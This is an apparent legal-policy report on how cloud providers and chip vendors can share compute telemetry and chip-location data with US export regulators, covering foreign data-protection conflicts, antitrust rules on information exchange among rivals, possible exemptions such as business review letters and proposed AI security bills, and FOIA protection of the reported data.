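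US courts are also reluctant to accept foreign law as an excuse for withholding evidence. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not deprive a US court of the power to demand it. Judges weigh how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether it is available another way, and how strongly each country's interests are affected.

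A dispute over three Chinese banks shows how that balance can work in a national-security case. US prosecutors wanted records of payments that they suspected had helped North Korea evade sanctions. The banks replied that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through the two countries' legal assistance agreement. In *In re Sealed Case* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against each bank, partly because earlier requests through that agreement had produced little. Prosecutors could make much the same argument about smuggled chips, but they would have a weaker case for records of lawful training runs.

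A company that tries to satisfy both countries may still receive a lighter penalty. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company made extensive efforts to get permission to produce bank records but failed to produce them because Swiss law prohibited it. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have dismissed the company's case for that failure. A vendor with records in China should therefore apply for approval there and keep proof that it did.

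The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a US cloud provider that receives a valid demand to hand over records it controls, even if it stores them abroad. A US subpoena to the parent company can reach login records in Ireland, and the provider may have to choose which country's law to break. Congress could reduce such conflicts by taking foreign law into account when it writes a reporting duty, as the June text of the Chip Security Act does. A company that shares the records voluntarily can't tell a European regulator that the law required it to.

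### Ways to share less

A location check can give BIS a result without the underlying data. A server in Frankfurt could measure how long a chip takes to reply and send BIS only the chip's serial number and the word "confirmed". BIS would not receive the chip's IP address or the location of the data centre. If a company owns the chip, that result would normally contain no personal data, and it would reveal little that trade-secret law protects.

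Local processing applies the same idea to usage records. The Irish subsidiary could analyse its logs in Ireland and report only whether any customer had passed a threshold. The analysis would still have to comply with the GDPR if it used personal data, but the names and addresses would stay in the EU. A US subpoena could still reach the logs if the US parent could retrieve them at will. BIS would also need a way to check the result, such as an independent auditor or a signed record from the software.

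Neither technique solves the problem in China, because a yes-or-no answer is still data. If someone in China stores that answer and sends it to BIS, Article 36 applies just as it would to a full log. A vendor has more freedom to report if it reports only what its own servers record outside China. Suppose a chip licensed for Malaysia has always responded to a server in Singapore, then stops. The server records the failure, so the vendor can report it without taking any stored data out of China. However, the Data Security Law claims to cover activities abroad that harm China's national security, so a vendor with business in China would still run some risk.

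## When does sharing telemetry break competition law?

Competition law matters mainly when data about one company reaches its rivals. A cloud provider that independently reports a customer to BIS gives its competitors no information they can use. But if several providers put their usage figures in a database that all of them can read, each could use the others' figures to set its prices. A dominant company can also break competition law without any agreement, for example by using data from its monitoring service to shut out a competitor.

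In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 bans monopolisation. Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union set similar rules. A company that loses a private US antitrust suit pays three times the harm it caused, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

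### One company reporting to a regulator

Section 1 and Article 101 apply only to companies that act together. If the provider in the running example tells BIS about its customer's 69 million chip-hours, it may breach the Stored Communications Act, but it has not made an agreement with a rival. US antitrust law also largely exempts petitions to the government.

The risk rises if providers decide together what to report, or if BIS shares what it learns with the industry. If BIS published a weekly table showing how busy each provider's chips were, the providers would learn a good deal about one another's business without having spoken. They would have a strong defence if BIS had decided on its own to publish the table, but a much weaker one if they had jointly asked for it.

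### How US courts judge an exchange between rivals

*United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) concerned 18 cardboard box makers with about 90% of sales in the southeastern United States. The companies irregularly asked each other for the last price charged to a particular customer, and usually answered because they expected the same in return. They never agreed what to charge, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that these exchanges amounted to an agreement, which was illegal because it limited price competition.

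Boxes made to the same specification were nearly identical, and buyers ordered only what they needed at the time, so a lower price moved orders from one seller to another without creating many new ones. A seller that knew a rival's price usually matched it, so nobody gained much by cutting prices. Justice Fortas, who agreed with the result, pointed to evidence that prices sometimes fell unusually sharply when companies stopped exchanging price information.

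Even an informal exchange between cloud providers may count as an agreement under competition law. If a compliance officer at one provider phones another provider to ask about a shared customer, and expects to return the favour, the two providers have probably made an agreement, though not necessarily an unlawful one.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) that exchanging information can also make a market more competitive. Courts therefore weigh the benefits and harms of each exchange, an approach called the rule of reason. They look mainly at the structure of the industry and the kind of information the companies share.

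In the same case, makers of plasterboard had phoned each other to check prices, and argued that they did so to comply with a law that limits price discrimination. The Court refused to exempt those calls from competition law. Likewise, a cloud provider that swapped prices or usage figures with a rival could not defend itself merely by saying that it was trying to comply with export controls.

The Second Circuit's *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001) shows how courts examine the information companies share. An Exxon employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies, with 80–90% of the industry's revenue, shared salary data and used it to hold down pay. A consulting firm collected and combined the data, but a company could get figures covering as few as three competitors. The data were current, employees could not see them, and the companies also met to discuss future salary budgets. The appeals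 court let the case go ahead.

The lower court thought jobs at different oil companies varied too much for the companies to coordinate pay. The Second Circuit answered that the companies had made the jobs comparable themselves, by matching each one to a benchmark job at Chevron and adjusting for the differences. Something similar could happen with compute. Providers' prices are hard to compare because their chips come with different networks, software and contract terms. Comparing them would be easier if a regulator required everyone to report in a common unit, such as H100-hours, and rivals could see the results.

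### How concentrated is the market?

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon received 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Their combined share of 62% is close to the 60% that the six largest box makers held in *Container*.

Three justices dissented in that case, partly because a new box maker needed only $50,000 to $75,000 to start. A company that wanted 20,000 AI chips at $30,000 each would need $600 million for the chips alone. Neoclouds have still entered the market and grown quickly, so AI chip rental may be less concentrated than cloud computing as a whole. A court would have to decide whether the relevant market is AI chip rental or all cloud computing, and that decision could determine the outcome.

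Chip sales are more concentrated. Estimates from 2025 put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at around 90%. Its share is lower if the market includes custom chips such as Google's.

### Three clouds and their weekly figures

Suppose clouds A, B and C each own 100,000 similar chips in one region. Each has 70% utilisation, meaning that customers have rented 70% of its chips, whether or not the chips are busy. Each cloud charges $2 per chip-hour and spends 40 cents of that on electricity and upkeep, so it earns about $18.8 million a week before fixed costs.

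Cloud A is considering cutting its price to $1.80. In this example, the cut would win it 7,500 chips' worth of business from each rival but bring no new customers into the market.

| | A's utilisation | A's weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges $2 | 70% | $18.8 million |
| A charges $1.80, rivals still charge $2 | 85% | $20.0 million |
| Everyone charges $1.80 | 70% | $16.5 million |

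The price cut earns A an extra $1.2 million a week until its rivals match it, then loses A about $2.4 million a week. If a new generation of chips will reset prices after 26 weeks, the cut is profitable only if the rivals take more than about 17 weeks to respond.

If the cloud providers share no data, B sees its own utilisation fall from 70% to 62.5% but doesn't know why. Demand may have dropped or a rival may have offered a private discount, and B might take months to find out which.

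Now suppose the three clouds see each other's figures every week, by region. B sees A's figure jump to 85% while its own and C's fall, so it knows that A cut its price and in which region. If both rivals match the cut after two weeks, A loses about $54 million by the end of the 26 weeks. A can work this out in advance, so it keeps its price at $2, and customers pay more even though nobody has discussed a price.

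Suppose instead that an independent trustee combines data from all regions and all three clouds into one quarterly figure, and publishes it three months after the quarter ends. If A cuts its price on the first day of a quarter, the figure covering that week appears about 26 weeks later, when it is useless to B. B may hear about the discount from customers sooner, but if that takes 20 weeks, A still ends up about $9 million ahead, so it has a reason to cut.

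Here the delay does more than the aggregation to stop providers from learning about their rivals. A combined figure published every week would stay at 70%, because customers had only moved from one cloud to another. But B could subtract its own chips and calculate that the other two now averaged 73.75%, so it would know that a rival had taken its business, though not which one.

| | Weekly figures for each cloud and region | One combined quarterly figure, three months late |
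|---|---|---|
| Age | Recent enough for rivals to answer a price cut | Too old to help them |
| Detail | Shows which cloud has idle chips, and where | Names nobody, though three contributors are few |
| Access | Only the three clouds | Everyone |
| US antitrust risk | High, especially if the clouds meet to discuss the figures | Much lower |

Public access can help because customers who know chips are idle can bargain for a better price. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a trade association's exchange of averaged statistics, which it also published in trade journals and sent to the Commerce Department. Publishing each cloud's weekly figures would inform customers, but it would also let rivals spot a price cut.

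### What replaced the old safety zones

Until 2023, companies could check a plan like this against a "safety zone" in US guidance first written for health care. The antitrust agencies would normally leave an exchange alone if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, no company supplied more than 25% of any figure, and nobody could identify an individual company's data. Even the trustee's quarterly figure would not meet these conditions, because it has only three contributors and each supplies a third of the data.

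The Justice Department withdrew this guidance in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did the same that July. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* says the withdrawal "left a notable gap". In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, and the FTC listed data sharing among the possible topics. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they do not appear to have issued it by early December.

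Companies therefore have to take what guidance they can from recent cases. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the government alleged that it used competing landlords' private data. Under a settlement that the Justice Department announced in November 2025, RealPage must stop using such data when it recommends rents. It may train its software on rivals' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old. The settlement also bars geographic models narrower than a state but imposes no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that a court approved the deal in May 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) notes that a group of states is still suing RealPage and three landlords.

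Agri Stats sold meat processors detailed reports on one another's prices, output and costs. It argued that the government had no evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, but the court refused to end the case on that ground, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The company settled in May 2026, just before trial. NTD's *Justice Department Settles Agri Stats Meat Pricing Case* (2026) reports that the settlement limits the data Agri Stats can collect and requires it to offer its data to meat buyers as well. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) called the settlement "a slap on the wrist". It still needed a judge's approval in May, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with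 Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026).

Neither settlement binds cloud providers, and neither produced a ruling on what is legal. A cautious provider might still use 12 months as a rough guide to how old shared data should be, and a whole state as a rough guide to how broad it should be.

A third dispute involves hotel occupancy data, which is much like GPU utilisation. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), guests alleged that Atlantic City casino hotels fed their current prices and occupancy into the same software, which recommended room rates to each of them. The hotels allegedly accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, according to the complaint. In July, the appeals court allowed the case to proceed.

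In 2025, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar case about the same software. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* attributes the different outcomes to whether the guests had plausibly alleged that the software combined rivals' private data. The Atlantic City guests still have to prove that it did.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gathers readings from many competing cloud providers, but it shows each customer only its own machines, so the service doesn't by itself pass data between rivals. Adding a feature that compared a provider's utilisation with its competitors' would bring the service much closer to what Agri Stats did.

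### European law

European law distinguishes agreements that restrict competition "by object" from those that restrict it only "by effect". Noerr's *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* (2025) explains that if an information exchange restricts competition by object, a regulator doesn't have to prove that it changed prices.

Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks a total of €225 million in 2019 for sharing data over more than ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Banco BPN/BIC Português and Others* (2024) that an exchange like this could restrict competition by object even if the banks had no other anticompetitive agreement. According to Wingerter (2024), in *Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung*, the exchange was serious because the banks swapped data every month in a concentrated market that was hard to enter,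 and because the data included current and planned credit spreads (the margin a bank adds to its own cost of borrowing) and each bank's lending volumes. A Lisbon appeals court threw out the fines in 2025 because the limitation period had expired.

The ruling is clearest on plans for future prices. It is less clear whether recent volumes alone would be enough, so it is hard to say how the Court would treat weekly utilisation figures. *Standalone Information Exchange* (Murray, 2024) suggests that the by-object presumption may not apply straightforwardly to less familiar kinds of exchange. However, the European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines list current and future production capacity among the data that companies should not share. Three cloud providers that told each other how many chips they had, how many were idle and how many more they had ordered would be at serious risk of breaking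 competition law.

The guidelines treat an exchange through a trade body, a shared database or a supplier much like a direct one. The company that runs the system can be liable too. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines against a consulting firm that had organised meetings and handled data for a cartel, although the firm did not sell the cartel's products.

Companies do not break Article 101 by sharing data that a law requires them to share, provided the law leaves them no choice. Article 101 still applies if the law leaves them some choice, or if an official merely encourages them to share. The guidelines advise companies to share no more than the law requires, and to use a trustee or combined figures where the data are sensitive. The banks had legal duties to publish some information, as Macfarlanes' *The €225m question* notes, but those duties did not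 protect the other information they exchanged. The court decisions on this defence concern laws in force inside the EU, so it is doubtful that a BIS rule would excuse a company.

### A dominant vendor's use of monitoring data

A company may lawfully have a monopoly, but it may not protect it by unfairly excluding competitors. Nvidia could use Fleet Intelligence to check whether its chips are where they should be, but also to see when a provider's Nvidia chips become less busy, which may mean the provider is moving work to chips from AMD or Google.

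Nvidia could respond by offering that provider a discount, which would usually be lawful. Putting the provider at the back of the queue for new chips would be much riskier. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the dominant newspaper in an Ohio town refused to carry advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. The Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolise. Nvidia could lower its risk by keeping monitoring data away from its sales staff, particularly now that it requires some foreign neoclouds to install the software.

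The European Commission has already dealt with a similar use of data at Amazon, whose own shop competes with independent sellers on its website. The Commission suspected Amazon of using those sellers' private sales data to decide what to sell, and in 2022 Amazon promised to stop. The EU's Digital Markets Act has since imposed a similar ban on services that the Commission designates. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

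### Cloud providers that report on their competitors

The largest cloud providers compete with the AI developers that rent their chips. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. In January 2025, FTC staff warned that partnerships like these could give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information about AI developers.

A duty to report large training runs would give providers a reason to study their customers more closely. In the running example, a provider that examined the customer's usage on day 100 could estimate that the run would pass 10²⁶ operations around day 145. If the provider's own AI team learned this, it could release a competing model sooner or cut prices just before the customer's launch.

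Providers would also have reasons to report unevenly. A provider might report a rival's ambiguous workload at once but accept a vague explanation from a developer in which it had invested billions of dollars. A fixed threshold in chip-hours would leave less room for this than a duty to report anything suspicious. Providers could also assign reporting to a compliance team barred from sharing what it learns with the people building models.

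Antitrust law would give the rival limited help. US courts seldom find monopoly power in a company with less than half the market, and EU regulators rarely find dominance below about 40%. Amazon's 29% share of cloud spending is below both levels, though defining the market more narrowly might change that. A customer whose data reached the provider's AI team would probably do better to sue for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets.

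### Agreements to refuse service

A provider may normally decide on its own to drop a customer, but if competing providers agree to drop the same customer, they may be organising a boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts without examining their effects, mainly where companies with market power cut off a competitor from something it needs. An AI developer often competes with the large cloud providers, so an agreement among those providers to deny it chips could fall into this category. Courts would be more likely to apply the rule of reason, which involves a full analysis of effects, to a similar agreement among neoclouds that build no models.

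Competitors that jointly refuse to deal with a customer may break competition law even if the customer has done something wrong. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott would be illegal even if state law prohibited the copying. The Court of Justice took the same approach in *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), where three Slovak banks had agreed to close a currency dealer's accounts. The banks said the dealer was operating without the licence it needed. The Court held this was irrelevant because enforcing the law was the authorities' job.

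Safety is also a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. Several others think the ordinary rules leave enough room for genuine safety cooperation.

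Providers have more freedom to warn each other about a customer than to agree on how to respond. In *Cement Manufacturers* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed rivals to share monthly reports on customers who were late in paying, according to Justia. The companies also shared details of contractors' orders to catch fraud. A contractor could order all the cement for one job from each of several makers at a fixed price and, if prices rose, take more than the job needed.

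A customer that split a training run between two clouds and lied to both about the run's size would be in a similar position to those contractors. The clouds could reasonably compare the customer's name and answers, but would not need to compare prices or spare capacity. If neither cloud had asked about the run's size, the customer would have deceived nobody, and the comparison would be harder to justify.

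Sharing a list of suspect customers can also lead to a boycott, even if no one expressly agrees to one. In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), lumber retailers circulated the names of wholesalers who sold directly to the public. The retailers never expressly promised to stop buying from those wholesalers, but the Supreme Court inferred an agreement from their later conduct.

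A customer will find it harder to prove that companies had an agreement if they reacted differently to the information they shared. In *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), financing companies allegedly exchanged information about a struggling retailer. The Third Circuit recalled in the casino case that some refused the retailer credit and some reduced its limit, but others increased it. The court dismissed the claim. Cloud providers that receive the same warning should each investigate the customer and record their own reasons for keeping or dropping it.

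Companies may not need an agreement when chips are smuggled. BIS could tell each company separately that the chips in the running example had reached an unlicensed country, and the export rules would then prohibit that company from servicing them.

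## Which antitrust exemptions and clearances are available?

Two cloud providers that want to find out whether they share a customer may need protection from antitrust law. An exemption would stop that law from applying to their exchange of information, while a clearance is only an agency's statement that it doesn't intend to sue. Neither the United States nor the European Union has an exemption or clearance process designed for companies that supply compute, so the providers would have to use one made for another purpose.

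| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement on cyber-threat sharing | Justice Department and FTC | Already published | Private and state lawsuits; data unrelated to cyber threats |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Often months | Private and state lawsuits; a later change of mind |
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 | A sponsoring agency and the Attorney General | Months | Most claims outside antitrust law |
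| Petitioning the government | A court, once someone sues | Length of the lawsuit | Exchanges between rivals; perhaps routine reports |
| Implied immunity | A court, once someone sues | Length of the lawsuit | Anything a regulator does not closely supervise |
| EU Article 101(3) | The company first, then a regulator or court | No advance decision | Fines and damages if the company judged wrongly |
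| EU guidance letter | European Commission | No fixed deadline | National regulators and courts |

### The 2014 statement and business review letters

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC tried to reassure companies that feared antitrust trouble if they warned rivals about hackers. The agencies thought that properly designed sharing of this highly technical information was unlikely to raise concerns (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock*, 2014). They do not appear to have withdrawn the statement. But they were still relying on their general guidelines for collaboration between competitors (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2014), which they withdrew in December 2024.

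Two cloud providers could cite the statement if they exchanged details of how a thief broke into customers' accounts, but it would not help them if they compared a paying customer's chip-hours.

If the statement doesn't cover a company's plan, the company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before starting. The department replies that it does or does not intend to sue, or declines to give a view. It can still sue later, though it says it has never prosecuted a company that fully disclosed its plan beforehand. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.

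The closest precedent is a business review letter from 2000. The Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, wanted energy companies to exchange security information, including live data about attacks. The Justice Department said it did not intend to sue, according to Next TV's *DOJ*. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that this depended on the companies discussing only physical and cyber security, not prices, purchasing or future products. In October 2014, the department issued its first business review letter since the agencies' joint policy statement, National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies’ Joint Policy Statements* (2014) reports.

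Suppose the customer in the running example rents 10,000 chips from each of two providers. The providers could propose that each send the customer's name and chip count to an independent trustee, which would alert BIS if the total passed a threshold and tell neither provider anything. That plan stays within the limits of the 2000 letter and might well get a similar answer. It would be harder to clear if the trustee reported back to the providers, because they would learn about a customer they both want to keep, whereas the power companies were exchanging facts about attackers.

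Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these reviews, which often take months, are too slow for researchers who find an urgent flaw in several companies' models. The delay matters less for a permanent reporting system, because the providers need to clear its design only once. The agencies can also work faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

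### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust lawsuits, including private ones, in return for close government supervision. The defence is permanent, like the Act's general immunity in section 707.

An agency with power under the Act, such as the Commerce Department, must first find that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it. The agency then consults the industry and drafts an agreement. The Attorney General must consult the chair of the FTC and find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Once the agreement starts, government officials attend the companies' meetings and keep records, and the antitrust agencies monitor what the companies do. An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews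 it.

A company that is sued must prove that it followed the agreement, and it loses the defence if it acted to violate antitrust law. Section 708 also gives a defence to some contract claims, but only for action taken during an emergency. The section does not authorise a provider to give BIS records that the Stored Communications Act protects.

The government has used section 708 mainly for shipping and medical supplies. The Maritime Administration sponsors agreements under which shipping companies plan how to provide vessels and tankers to the military. In August 2020, about five months after the pandemic emergency began, the Federal Emergency Management Agency completed an agreement for medical supplies. The shipping agreements are a useful model because they let competitors discuss capacity, which would otherwise raise antitrust concerns.

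Commerce does not appear to have sponsored an agreement for compute suppliers. It could make a good case for an agreement on smuggled chips, since the purpose would be to keep the chips from foreign militaries. An agreement to detect every large training run would be harder to justify, unless Commerce could explain how a lawful run threatened national defence.

### Petitions to the government

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, US antitrust law does not punish companies for asking the government to act, even if they hope to hurt a competitor. The doctrine began with the Supreme Court case *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), in which railways had campaigned for laws that would harm trucking companies. Later cases extended the protection to requests made to agencies and courts, but not to sham requests that a company uses only to burden a rival.

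A vendor that asks BIS to investigate smuggled chips is petitioning the government, but a provider that sends BIS a monthly usage file is in a weaker position because it may not be asking for anything. In *Litton Systems v. AT&T* (1983), AT&T had set terms that made it harder for customers to connect other companies' equipment, and had filed those terms with its regulator. The Second Circuit held that the filing did not turn AT&T's business decision into a request for government action. In *In re Buspirone* (2002), a federal court in New York similarly refused to protect a drug company that had submitted patent information to the Food and Drug Administration, which simply published what it received.

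By the same reasoning, a report that BIS only keeps on file may not count as a petition. The doctrine also would not cover providers that exchanged usage figures with each other before deciding what to tell BIS.

### When regulation displaces antitrust law

Courts occasionally find that Congress meant a regulator to govern a subject instead of antitrust law. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors alleged that investment banks had conspired to make buyers of newly issued shares pay more than the official price. The Supreme Court blocked the lawsuit because applying antitrust law would have clashed with securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission had authority over the banks' conduct and was using it, the conduct was central to the securities market, and antitrust courts might have imposed conflicting rules. The Court also feared that banks would avoid lawful cooperation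 because juries might mistake it for a conspiracy.

Cloud providers have a similar fear but no comparable regulator. BIS controls exports and does not supervise how providers exchange data about customers in the United States. If Commerce used the Chip Security Act to require a particular exchange of chip locations, companies that complied would have a better argument for an implied exemption. They could still lose, because courts are reluctant to infer an exemption that Congress did not write.

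A state can also replace competition with regulation. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that states can use this power to let AI companies coordinate on safety. For this exemption, the Supreme Court requires a clearly stated policy and active state supervision, so a law that only told cloud providers to cooperate would not be enough. Virginia, for example, would need officials who could review a data exchange and stop it.

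### European exemptions

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, and it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must restrict competition no more than necessary and must not eliminate it in a substantial part of the market. In 2004 the European Commission stopped approving agreements in advance, so companies now judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions and must prove that it does if challenged.

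The condition about consumers is awkward for compute data. The Commission generally looks for benefits to the customers a restriction affects, here the companies that rent chips. If two cloud providers exchange data to detect large training runs, the safety benefit goes mostly to the public. The providers could more easily justify an exchange that also protected their customers, for instance from account theft.

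Companies that share data because a law compels them to may also have only a temporary defence. Italy once required its match manufacturers to belong to a consortium that divided production among them. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must set aside a law that requires companies to break EU competition rules. The authority could not penalise the companies for what the law had forced them to do before the authority's decision became final, but it could penalise them if they continued afterwards. If a European government ordered cloud providers to exchange weekly utilisation figures, the order might therefore protect them only until a competition authority set it aside.

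Companies with a new or unresolved question can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, though the Commission may decline. It normally will not fine a company that relies on a letter in good faith, but national competition authorities and courts do not have to follow the letter. In July 2025, the Commission issued letters on port operators' joint purchases of low-emission equipment and on carmakers' joint negotiation of patent licences, which suggests that it will consider quite specific plans.

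### What AI companies have asked for

AI developers have asked for antitrust relief so they can share information about dangerous models and coordinate a slowdown, but none appears to have requested or received it for sharing compute telemetry.

Cloud providers already cooperate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Just Security describes how its members handle distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation campaigns, and that they had not discussed how to counter them at all.

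The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt exchanges of information and assistance about listed AI security risks from antitrust law. These risks include theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and AI that could help someone develop biological weapons. The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it in July, after their similar amendment to the defence bill.

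The bill's sponsors mainly have AI developers in mind, but it protects any "non-Federal entity", which includes cloud providers and chip vendors. One risk listed in the bill is that China might secretly train AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. If two cloud providers suspected that a Chinese government body controlled the customer in the running example, they might be able to compare records to find out. If the customer were an ordinary Brazilian start-up, its 69 million chip-hours would not bring it within the bill.

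The bill bars companies from exchanging prices and costs under the exemption, but unlike CISA 2015 it does not expressly rule out customer lists. Sharing those lists would help providers look for training runs split between them, but it would also let them exchange more commercially useful data. In return, companies would have to use what they learned only for security and limit internal access to it. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for a security purpose. That could take a long time, whereas CISA 2015 requires courts to dismiss cases promptly.

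Like section 708, the bill would not override the Stored Communications Act.

Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier version in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have denied the exemption whenever the Justice Department or the FTC determined that companies were behaving anticompetitively. The July bill is safer for companies because it leaves that question to a court. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted an exemption by 9 December, so companies would need to check the final text of the defence bill for it.

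*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate proposal from October that would have a federal agency write guidance on distillation. Technical guidance would not by itself protect anyone from an antitrust lawsuit.

The September 2026 White House Accord does not appear to provide an antitrust exemption or clearance either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which companies can carry out without exchanging data with rivals. Nvidia took part, but a voluntary accord cannot suspend the Sherman Act.

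### Are exemptions a good idea?

Opponents of an exemption argue that companies don't need one. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Miller thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. Most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 also opposed a formal exemption, though several wanted guidance or faster review letters. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

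They also worry that immunity would shelter collusion. If a broad exemption covered the weekly utilisation figures in the earlier three-cloud example, customers would pay the higher price and have no antitrust claim. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

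Supporters reply that lawful sharing is still risky when anyone can sue over it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points to triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who do not have to follow the federal agencies' decisions. A company might win and still spend years in court, so its lawyers may advise against even a harmless exchange. Just Security adds that the 2014 statement did not end companies' fears about cyber-threat sharing, and that Congress then passed CISA 2015.

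Such claims can arrive within days. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement, largely through those public statements (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

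The lawsuit supports the claim that companies face a real risk, but an agreement to slow development is much harder to defend than an exchange of security data. It is also unclear how much the fear of lawsuits holds companies back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work. Contributors to Just Security who helped develop the legislation acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

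The case for an exemption is weaker for compute data than for distillation. AI developers may need to speak to each other to recognise a copying campaign, but cloud providers can each send their figures to BIS, which can add them up. Felstead argues that a legal duty to pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, and the same is true of a legal duty to report. An exemption would be more useful if Congress wanted providers to find split training runs themselves, without going through a regulator.

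## How is the data protected once the government holds it?

Immunity for sharing data is worth much less if rivals, litigants or other agencies can get the data later. Suppose Congress gave the cloud provider in the running example complete immunity, and the provider told BIS about its customer's 69 million chip-hours. If a rival AI developer could get that figure from BIS with a public-records request, the customer would be no better off than if the provider had told the rival directly. The customer couldn't sue the provider, but it could take its next $140 million contract elsewhere.

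### Public-records requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. CISA 2015 exempts cyber threat indicators, but most compute data falls outside that law. Companies would more often rely on FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else.

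Under a 1974 test, information that a company had to supply was confidential only if its release would hamper the government's future collection of information or cause substantial competitive harm, so the company usually had to show some damage. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* describes. The case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked for each store's food stamp revenue. The Court held that the figures were confidential because stores customarily kept them private and the government had promised to do so too, according to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

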